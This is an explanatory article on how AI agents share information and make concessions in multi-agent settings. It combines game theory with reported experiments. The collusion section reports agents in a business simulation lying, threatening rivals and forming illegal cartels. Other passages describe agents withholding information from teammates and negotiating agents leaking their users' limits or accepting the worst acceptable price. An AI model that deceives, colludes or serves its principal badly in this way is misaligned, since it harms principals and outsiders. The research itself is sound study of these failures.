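# Coordination and self-interest in multi-agent AI systems: when agents should share information or compromise

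## The two choices: what to share and what to give up

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents act in the same environment, and how well each one does depends partly on what the others do. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and messages to pursue a goal someone has set for it, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Some agents share a principal, as when a company splits a programming job among ten copies of one model. Others work for different people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) points out that people's agents already interact over codebases, calendars and budgets, where their requests compete but leave room for useful compromises. The terms for describing these interactions come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

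Suppose Maya and Tom each need an hour in the same consulting room on Thursday. Only the ten o'clock and three o'clock slots remain, and both would prefer ten. Each has an AI assistant that cannot see the other person's diary. Three o'clock would be a nuisance for Maya, but Tom has a medical appointment then that took him months to get. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent or its principal. Say the morning slot has a payoff of 10 for either person, the afternoon slot 8 for Maya and 2 for Tom, and no booking 0. The two payoffs add up to 18 if Maya takes the afternoon and 12 if Tom does. If both assistants insist on ten and the booking system rejects the clash, neither person gets a slot.

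Tom's assistant has to decide what to tell Maya's. It could say nothing, say that three o'clock is very difficult, or explain about the appointment. This is a choice about disclosure, which means giving another agent information it did not have, whether exact or coarse. A coarse message is enough here, because Maya's assistant does not need the medical reason. Each assistant also has to decide whether to concede, which means accepting less for its own user to improve the joint result. The total is higher if Maya yields, because she would give up 2 points and save Tom 8. But Maya's assistant works for Maya, and more information does not settle whether it should concede.

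An agent's choice about what to share is separate from its choice about what to give up. Tom's assistant could reveal his whole diary and still insist on ten o'clock, and Maya's could accept the afternoon at once without telling anybody anything. *SocialReasoning-Bench*, Microsoft's test of whether agents serve their users' interests, compares an agent's position to that of an attorney or an estate agent, who owes a client care, loyalty and confidentiality. Confidentiality bears on what to share and loyalty on what to give up, and an agent can honour one duty while neglecting the other.

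Experiments have found agents making mistakes in both choices. In *CalBench*, by Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), five agents managed five private calendars and scheduled five meetings in a row, each with three participants. Moving an existing commitment carried a penalty, and in half the tasks the penalty was larger for some commitments than for others. Agents could not share their penalty figures but could describe difficulty in words. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, reported its availability at least as often as the other models did, but mentioned its own penalties or constraints far less often (6.3% against 29.2%). In the tasks with varied penalties, its calendars had 1.49 units of avoidable disruption per game, compared with 0.24 to 0.59 for the other six models. It also divided the burden least evenly. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, revealed the least about its calendars but had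 the least avoidable disruption and the fairest split, so revealing little did not by itself lead to poor results. Sending more messages did not reliably help either. Zou and colleagues conclude that results depend on whether messages contain useful facts about availability and penalties. Their numbers fit this conclusion, but they compared models that differ in many ways and did not separately vary how much the agents disclosed.

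Microsoft studied how agents concede by having AI buyers bargain with an AI seller over a single product. Each side had a private limit, and the seller opened above the most the buyer's user would pay. The buyers almost always closed a deal, but all four models tested in that role ended at or near the worst price their users could accept. GPT-4.1 mostly neither gathered information nor pushed back. The other three bargained diligently and still got a poor result in roughly 90% of tasks. Explicit instructions to fight for the user helped a little. All four models now have successors, so the size of the problem may have changed.

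Maya and Tom are in a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly agree (neither wants a clash) and partly conflict (both want ten o'clock). Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, say that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive. Two small models show what makes these interactions hard.

### The prisoner's dilemma

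In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, persuaded a pair of colleagues to play a simple game a hundred times in succession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners, each tempted to confess against the other, to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. For AI agents a shared computing budget makes a better story. Two agents draw on it, and each either asks only for what it needs (cooperates) or grabs as much as it can (defects), without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs, with A's first in each cell, are:

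| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A one more point in either case, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same reasoning holds for B. Two agents that each pursue their own payoff therefore get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating.

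A can conclude that it should defect without predicting B's move or knowing B's payoffs. Even if B announces that it will cooperate and A believes it, A still does best by defecting, which earns it 3. Sharing information is therefore not enough to get the two agents to the better outcome.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest testing for one by having all the players announce their strategies at once and seeing whether anyone wants to reconsider. Under mutual cooperation, either agent would want to, since switching raises its payoff from 2 to 3. If only one agent cooperates, it would switch to get 1 instead of 0. Under mutual defection, neither would switch, since doing so alone lowers an agent's payoff from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is in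 this sense a self-enforcing agreement, though it may be a bad one and may not predict behaviour. Holt and Roth note that people in many experiments have cooperated at least to some degree, but they argue that such cooperation is unstable because each player can still gain by defecting.

Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Outcomes that allow no further Pareto improvement make up the Pareto frontier. Being on the frontier is a weak standard, because the cell where A gets 3 and B gets 0 is also on it. Any move away from that cell would lower A's payoff. The total payoff distinguishes the outcomes better. It is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one exploits the other, and 2 when both defect. Taking turns at exploiting each other would also be worse for the agents than steady cooperation,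 since each would average 1.5 per round instead of 2.

Game theorists call any setting like this, in which each agent does better by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate, a social dilemma. The known solutions, such as repeated play, mediators and binding contracts, change either the payoff from defecting or the strategies the agents can choose.

### A buyer and a seller

The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, but compromise usually comes in degrees, as when a buyer and seller negotiate a price. A buyer values an item at *v* = 100, and supplying it costs the seller *c* = 60. At a price *p*, the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargainers, uses the same payoffs for its AI buyers and sellers.

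The disagreement point is what each side gets without an agreement, which here is zero for both. Any price between 60 and 100 is a Pareto improvement on it. The price cancels out when we add the two gains: (*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) = *v* − *c* = 40. This surplus of 40 is the total gains, which is the sum of the payoffs of everyone counted (here, only the buyer and the seller), measured against no agreement. As long as a sale takes place, the price affects how the buyer and seller divide the surplus but not its size.

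To measure how evenly a deal divides the surplus, one can multiply the two gains instead of adding them. The result is the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so in this example it peaks at 20 × 20 = 400, at a price of 80. Dividing by that maximum puts the measure on a scale from 0 to 1:

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

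| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total gains | Normalised Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 95 | 5 | 35 | 40 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

With these numbers the formula reduces to 1 − ((*p* − 80)/20)². The score falls faster as the price moves further from an even split. It is 1 at an even split, 0.75 when the price is 10 points away, and 0 when it is 20 points away.

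Another advantage of multiplying is that the result doesn't depend on the units. Suppose someone records the seller's gains on a scale a hundred times finer. The sum of the two numbers would now be largest at a price of 100, since each extra point of price adds 100 to the seller's figure and takes 1 from the buyer's. The product becomes a hundred times larger at every price, so it still peaks at 80. This independence from scale is one of four conditions that Nash set for a reasonable bargain. The others are that the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, that it treats identical positions identically, and that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change it. Only the outcome that maximises the product meets all four. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the result still holds if the Pareto condition is replaced by individual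 rationality, which requires that bargaining leave each side better off than no agreement would.

Two AI agents may not settle at 80. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* assumes highly rational bargainers of equal skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. An agent may instead know only its own principal's limit. It can ask for a better price, but the other side may refuse, and Hammond and colleagues trace bargaining failures to this trade-off. If the buyer's agent will not go above 70 and the seller's will not go below 85, the principals lose the whole 40, although any price in between would have suited them both. The price of 80 is best treated as a standard for judging deals. It can also guide design. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, the agents' designers agree on rules that maximise the product, and no agent has to aim for this while bargaining.

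The sale also shows that sharing information and conceding are separate choices. A buyer's agent could reveal the buyer's limit of 100 and then refuse to pay more than 65, sharing everything that matters but conceding almost nothing. It could also hide the limit and accept a price of 95, conceding almost as much as it can.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three types, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

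Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. To illustrate it, the team trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on different road rules. One learned the American practice of pulling right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows that two competent agents with the same goal can still block the road, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the team deliberately gave the agents conflicting rules.

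Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that falls short of the Pareto frontier, even if no one is hostile. Mutual defection counts, and so does a failed sale between a buyer willing to pay 100 and a seller willing to accept 60. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which is convenient for that user but would be ruinous if it became common practice.

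A buyer's agent that agrees to a price of 99 has served its principal badly, much as the agents in Microsoft's test did, even though the sale lies on the frontier and so does not count as conflict. Economists call this shortfall agency loss. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the term to AI, where it means the gap between the outcome a principal intended and the one the system delivers. Agency loss matters as much as the three failures on the list when deciding how much an agent should concede.

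Collusion is coordination among some agents that benefits them at the expense of outsiders, or of the principals they serve, where people expected them to act independently. The prisoner's dilemma can model this. Suppose the two agents set prices for rival shops, where cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. The move from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is a Pareto improvement for the shops. But if the high price also costs their customers 3, the shops gain 2 between them while shops and customers together lose 1. Cooperation is then harmful overall, although the agents' incentives are the same as before.

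Because the same behaviour can be welcome or harmful, guarding against one failure can worsen another. A good message channel would have prevented Maya and Tom's clash, but it would also let two shops fix prices. An agent that yields readily prevents deadlock but is easier to exploit. An agent that keeps its principal's limit secret is harder to exploit, but it may lose a sale that both sides wanted.

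Training can produce the same tension. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses agents trained to work as subordinates under a directing agent. OpenAI believes that such training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents, and Anderson argues that strong deference to a group's goals makes large-scale collusion more likely. Anthropic, in contrast, trained its Claude models to resist adversarial agents, and also gave them training specific to business tasks. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, Claude then lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels, so training meant to protect against exploitation may have contributed to both conflict and collusion. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both kinds of training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. This is fair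 evidence that the training was responsible, but because both kinds were removed at once, it doesn't show which of them caused the behaviour.

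## Pooling information among agents with the same goal

Suppose one employer ran both Maya's and Tom's assistants and wanted only the highest total payoff. Neither assistant would gain by hiding its user's difficulties. Tom's would report that three o'clock is very hard for him, and Maya's would take the afternoon slot. Agents with the same goal don't need to bargain over who gives way, so they mainly have to decide what to share. In theory they should share everything useful, but in experiments they often fail to, and sometimes sharing makes the result worse.

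### Why more information cannot hurt an ideal team

Take a doctor who chooses a treatment after a blood test, and suppose a scan becomes available as well. The doctor can still follow the old rule and ignore the scan. The best rule that uses both results must therefore do at least as well, on average, as the best rule that uses the blood test alone. If *θ* is the patient's true condition, *s* the blood test, *t* the scan, *a* the treatment and *u* the payoff, then

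max E[*u*(*a*(*s*, *t*), *θ*)] ≥ max E[*u*(*a*(*s*), *θ*)],

where each side uses the best available rule for choosing *a*. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. The condition is that someone could imitate the second source by adding random noise to the first. A blurred copy of a scan can never be more useful than the original, whatever the doctor has to decide.

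Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner extended this reasoning to groups in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members see different things and control different actions but receive the same payoff. If one member shares what it has seen, the team can still act as it did before, so the best payoff it can reach does not fall. Messages that take time or money to send may still not be worth sending. The argument assumes that members pursue the same payoff and respond to the information in the best possible way. An opponent could use the information against the agent that shared it.

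Language models often don't meet the second assumption. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that pass each other short summaries with agents that see the whole history of a task. A summary contains no information about the task that isn't in the full history. Yet agents did better with the summary when it kept nearly everything relevant, and weaker models gained the most. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the summary removing distracting material. Stronger models can find what they need in a long history, so they gain less from a summary and lose more when it leaves something out.

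How much a team gains from pooling depends on whether its members' information is independent. Suppose three agents each judge whether a machine is faulty, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents, the vote is right 83.7% of the time. But if the agents all rely on the same sensor reading, they are all right or all wrong, and the vote is right only 70% of the time, however many agents take part. Copies of one model that read the same documents may be close to this second case.

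### When sharing is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents share information when they lose nothing by it. Ten copies of one model each began with a different portion of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory listed who held each piece. In each of 20 rounds, an agent could request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks, as often as it liked. The prompt told every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate. Sending a piece left the sender's own revenue unchanged, so even a selfish agent had no reason to refuse.

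The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, which gives 10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 cycles = 200 tasks. A simple program following this policy completed 204, because copies of the pieces spread and some tasks needed fewer requests. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that optimum and OpenAI's o3 only 17%, while o3-mini, a weaker model than o3, reached 50%. General ability barely correlated with the results (*r* = 0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

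To find out why agents fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one test, software made every necessary request and the agents had to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the agents had to ask. The figures are percentages of the optimum.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
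| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, did very well when replies were automated and very badly when only requests were automated. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models could do the work but withheld information. For o3, the agents' private notes support this conclusion, since about 39% of them contained language about withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of data "will be a great bargaining chip", even though it had nothing to bargain for.

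The diagnosis fits o3-mini poorly. With nothing automated, it answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its notes suggested deliberate withholding. Yet its output fell by two thirds when software made sure that every agent asked for everything it needed. Its reply rate dropped to 76.5%, and it submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it already had all the pieces, down from 95.4%. Leaving those tasks unsubmitted reduced its own revenue without withholding anything from its teammates.

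These two losses multiply. If each of the four pieces arrived with probability 0.765, all four would arrive about 34% of the time, and submitting 60.7% of those tasks would give 21%. This rough calculation ignores late replies and pieces that an agent already holds, but it comes close to the observed 17% without assuming that any agent refused on purpose. Perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed the model. Doubling the number of agents to 20, which also meant more messages to handle, cut o3-mini's submission rate to 46.8%. Yadav and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their reply rates are uncertain because an appendix gives 70.5% instead of 95% for what appear to be the same o3-mini runs.

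The test with automatic requests therefore cannot cleanly separate unwillingness from confusion, because the agents still had to both reply and submit tasks. Even o3 submitted only 43% of its ready tasks in that test, but it submitted all of them when replies were automatic.

Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. The first told agents the best policy, which was to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit at once. It improved every model and doubled GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information it shared. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. But o3's reply rate rose only from 60% to 69%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45% to 77%, so the bonus seems to have done more than increase sharing. The third remedy hid the other agents'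 revenues, in case seeing them encouraged rivalry. GPT-4.1-mini's output rose from 12 tasks to 25, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. Because this remedy also removed public notices and the agent's own earlier notes, the cause of either change is unclear.

### Sharing without instructions

All eight of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models in November 2026. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each could test only eight inputs per function. In the main comparison, all five had the same functions, so pooling their tests would give each agent five times as much data. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but did not say that other agents existed or ask anyone to use the board. Each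 agent was scored only on its own predictions, so the agents had no common goal, but helping the others did not lower an agent's own score.

Google's Argon 4 benefited most. Its average score rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it. A perfect score is 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. Three Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) posted nothing. Claude Fable 5.1 posted about five messages per run but gained little, because its agents mostly solved the problems alone and then posted final summaries too late to help anyone.

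The timing of messages helps explain Argon's lead. In one run that Eichhorn and colleagues examined closely, the Astra agents first compared results after using seven of their eight tests per function, too late to divide up the remaining work. An Argon agent asked the others early on to hold their tests, and they then ran complementary tests. Argon gained three times as much as Astra while sending fewer messages.

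Agents also need some sign that their information is relevant to others. With 16 tests per function, Sol agents whose functions all matched posted about 32 messages per run after first reading a teammate's message. When none of their functions matched, they posted only about 8. When each agent had 32 tests, the gains from the board largely disappeared.

Newer models do not share information reliably, and general ability does not explain the differences in how often they share. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could save intermediate results that another agent needed, in a store that the prompt described as being for their own convenience. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano saved the results every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 9 of 50 trials, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. All four models read a partner's result when one was available.

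### Facts that matter only in combination

In the tests described so far, an agent could often tell what would help another. Sharing well is harder when an agent does not know which of its facts the others lack. Social psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which all members of a group know the same facts favouring the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one are scattered among them.

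*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and some walking trails to North Hill. All four agents know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill. But a high river alone does not close a bridge, so the agent that knows about it may see no reason to mention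 it.

People do badly at such tasks too. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise decades of studies in which groups spent far more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. Li and colleagues found that discussion raised people's accuracy on three such tasks from 12.5% to 38.5%, well below the 60.4% people reached when they had all the facts.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports the same kind of test on recent Claude models. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case. These groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance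 because the facts their agents had in common favored the worse option, and discussion failed to correct this. The Mythos 5 results show that a model can largely overcome the problem.

To find out whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues had each agent's first message include everything it knew. On 18 tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 4% to 93%, and that of Gemini-2.5-Flash groups from 17% to 98%. Both models could reason well enough once the agents had shared all the facts. Simply asking agents to share everything was much less effective, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 47% on three tasks.

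Full disclosure would be impractical for agents that have each read thousands of pages, but a short procedure worked almost as well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 80%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's to 73%. Instructing one of four agents to argue against the others was less dependable. It doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

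A controller can also choose which agent speaks next. Babu and colleagues built one that picks the agent that has said least when the group needs new evidence, and the agent that disagrees most when the group needs a challenge. Groups using this controller were more accurate than groups that used fixed turns or open discussion.

Another approach is to train agents to recognise which facts will help. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, had small models pick the best of several options from a table of ratings, with each agent seeing only part of the table. The training measured how surprising the right answer *y*\* would be to the team, given what each agent *i* knew (*K*ᵢ):

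team surprisal = −Σᵢ log₂ P(*y*\* | *K*ᵢ)

An agent earned a reward for a message that reduced this sum. If a rating raised the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, it reduced the sum by two bits, one for each teammate. Agents earned nothing for repeating a rating that everyone knew or for a lucky guess. A true rating can make the right option look worse until other ratings arrive, as a single fact can in a hidden-profile task, so Chen and colleagues did not penalise agents for sharing such ratings. After this training, all three models did better on all seven collaboration tasks that they had not seen before.

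### When everyone gets the same message

A message that reaches everyone can also lead too many agents to make the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied this with 50 copies of GPT-5.4 Mini that chose between two identical roads each day. If *n* of the 50 took a road, the trip lasted 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes. An even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The agents remembered their own recent trips, and the daily broadcast varied between conditions:

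| Daily broadcast | Mean travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning and met the same crowd again. The tip alone helped, bringing them close to an even split. But when the warning was added, about 96% of them took one road, because each avoided the emptier road in case the others took it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes, and any one of the 47 could have cut its trip to 26.4 minutes by switching. Hardly any did, and the pattern never broke in runs of 100 days.

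Each driver in this game wanted a short trip for itself, so the drivers were not a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the jam to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model read the same sentence and draw the same conclusion. Selfishness does not explain it, because almost every agent would have gained by leaving the jam. Two of their results support the similarity explanation. Warning only 5 of 20 agents, and giving the rest the previous day's travel times, cut the average trip to 65 minutes. Human groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes with the warning, because some people tended to follow the tip and others to avoid it.

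The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 Mini did much better, with times of 70 to 75 minutes, when allowed to reason before answering. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. The prompts always told agents to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

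In mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. Someone who delegates a choice like this to an agent could do worse than people who choose for themselves.

Similar behaviour appeared in Anthropic's experiments. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents competing for a limited job queue made 2.4 million requests in one run, but the system accepted 117 jobs.

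One remedy is to make the agents' inputs differ. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, nine agents each had one job left to run. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. After the agents learned that A had recovered from a failure, those built on GPT-6.1 Sol all chose A and completed six jobs. Each had a 6 in 9 chance of success, but any one of them could have switched to B and been certain to succeed. If every agent had independently chosen A with a probability of about 0.74, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

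Ezaki and colleagues then put a random number in each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. When the nine numbers differed, Sol's groups completed 7.25 jobs on average, and groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rose from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents saw the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12. Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both cases, so the improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. The random numbers did not clearly help Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, which still sent almost everything to A. Haiku did better with an explicit rule that assigned agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and the rest to A, and its groups completed 7.46 jobs.

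*Social Value of Public Information* (Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, 2002) shows that shared information can do harm even when every agent reasons perfectly. In its model, each agent wants to be close to the truth, but also wants to match the others better than the average agent does. One agent's gain from matching is another's loss, so only accuracy affects the group's total. Each agent has a private reading and also hears a public announcement. Because everyone hears the announcement, it helps each agent predict what the others will do, so agents rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

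If *α* is the precision of the announcement (one divided by its error variance), *β* the precision of a private reading, and *r* the weight that agents put on matching, each agent gives the announcement a weight of

*α* / (*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*)

Suppose the private readings have an error variance of 1 and the announcement has an error variance of 8, so that *β* = 1 and *α* = 1/8. Agents that cared only about accuracy (*r* = 0) would give the announcement a weight of 1/9, and their average squared error would fall from 1 to 0.89. With *r* = 0.75, the weight rises to 1/3 and the average squared error is (1/3)² × 8 + (2/3)² × 1 = 1.33, so the group would be better off without the announcement.

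This happens whenever *α*/*β* is less than 2*r* − 1, which requires that agents care more about matching each other than about the truth, and that the announcement be less precise than each agent's own reading. Lars Svensson objected in 2006 that the second condition rarely holds for central banks, the main subject of the debate, because their information is usually at least as good as any one trader's.

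## How disclosure changes a bargain

In a sale, unlike in a team, the other side may deliberately use a fact against the agent that shared it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) distinguishes two uses of information in a bargain. Value discovery is finding trades that make the parties better off, and value capture is securing a larger share of the gains for one side. The same fact can serve both purposes. In the earlier example, a buyer values an item at 100 and supplying it costs the seller 60. If the seller's agent learns the buyer's limit, it knows a sale is possible, but it also knows it can charge almost 100.

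### What each side risks by revealing its limit

Suppose the buyer will pay at most 100 and the seller's cost is 60. If the seller's agent knows the buyer's limit and can make one final offer, it can ask for 99. The buyer still does slightly better by accepting than by walking away, but it gains 1 point instead of the 20 it would get from an even split. The seller runs the same risk, because a buyer's agent that knows the seller's cost and makes the final offer can offer 61.

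Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured the risk of disclosing a limit with a scripted opponent. Once the opponent learned an agent's limit, it offered exactly that amount and refused to move. A simple program that kept its user's limit secret won an average of 70% of the maximum possible. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the program won nothing.

Language models negotiating for a user often revealed the user's limit. Across 17 open-weight models, agents stated the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one case, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if the credit was less than $145, and the two sides settled at $145.

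Liu deliberately made the opponent harsher than current models, which often fail to exploit what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, the better-informed side did worse. The buyer and seller each named a price in every round, and the sale went through once the buyer's price reached the seller's. Buyers took 58–70% of the surplus, depending on the model, when only the seller knew both sides' price limits, and sellers took 62–68% when only the buyer knew them. The uninformed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while the informed agents made milder opening offers and conceded more.

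The order of moves may explain part of the difference. Erdogan's team ran a version of the sale with only two messages, an offer and a reply. When the seller made the offer and was the only one to know both limits, sellers in all ten models tested earned more than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. But when the buyer made the offer, sellers with the same knowledge earned the same or less in nine of the ten. Knowing the other side's limit helps an agent set the price if it makes the final offer, but is of little use if it can only accept or refuse.

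### When secrecy prevents a sale

If both agents keep their limits secret, they may miss a sale that would have suited both principals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully prevent this. Their result applies when the possible values of the buyer and the seller overlap, so that neither side can be sure a sale is worthwhile. No procedure can then satisfy all of these conditions:

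- A sale takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Each side does best by acting on its true limit.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

An example shows why. Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If a sale takes place whenever *v* is greater than *c*, a buyer with value *v* gets the item with probability *v*/100. Such a buyer is tempted to pretend that its value is a little lower, in order to pay less. To remove the temptation, the procedure must let the buyer's expected gain rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of getting the item. A buyer with value *v* must therefore expect to gain at least

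∫₀ᵛ (*t*/100) d*t* = *v*²/200.

Averaged over all possible buyers, this gain is 16.7. Sellers are tempted to exaggerate their costs, so by the same reasoning they must also gain 16.7 on average. But the gains from all worthwhile sales average only 16.7 per bargain, half of what the procedure would have to hand out, so an outsider would have to supply the other 16.7.

Without a subsidy, the best available procedure in this example allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. This rules out about 44% of worthwhile sales, but those sales have the smallest gains, so the procedure still achieves 84% of the total possible gains.

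A simple procedure achieves this. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the buyer names two thirds of its value plus 8.3, and the seller names two thirds of its cost plus 25. With a value of 100 and a cost of 60, the buyer names 75 and the seller 65, and they trade at 70. If the buyer's value is only 80, the buyer names 61.7 and the sale fails, although it would have created a gain of 20. It fails because each side shifted its price to get a better deal, and the two shifts add up to more than the gain.

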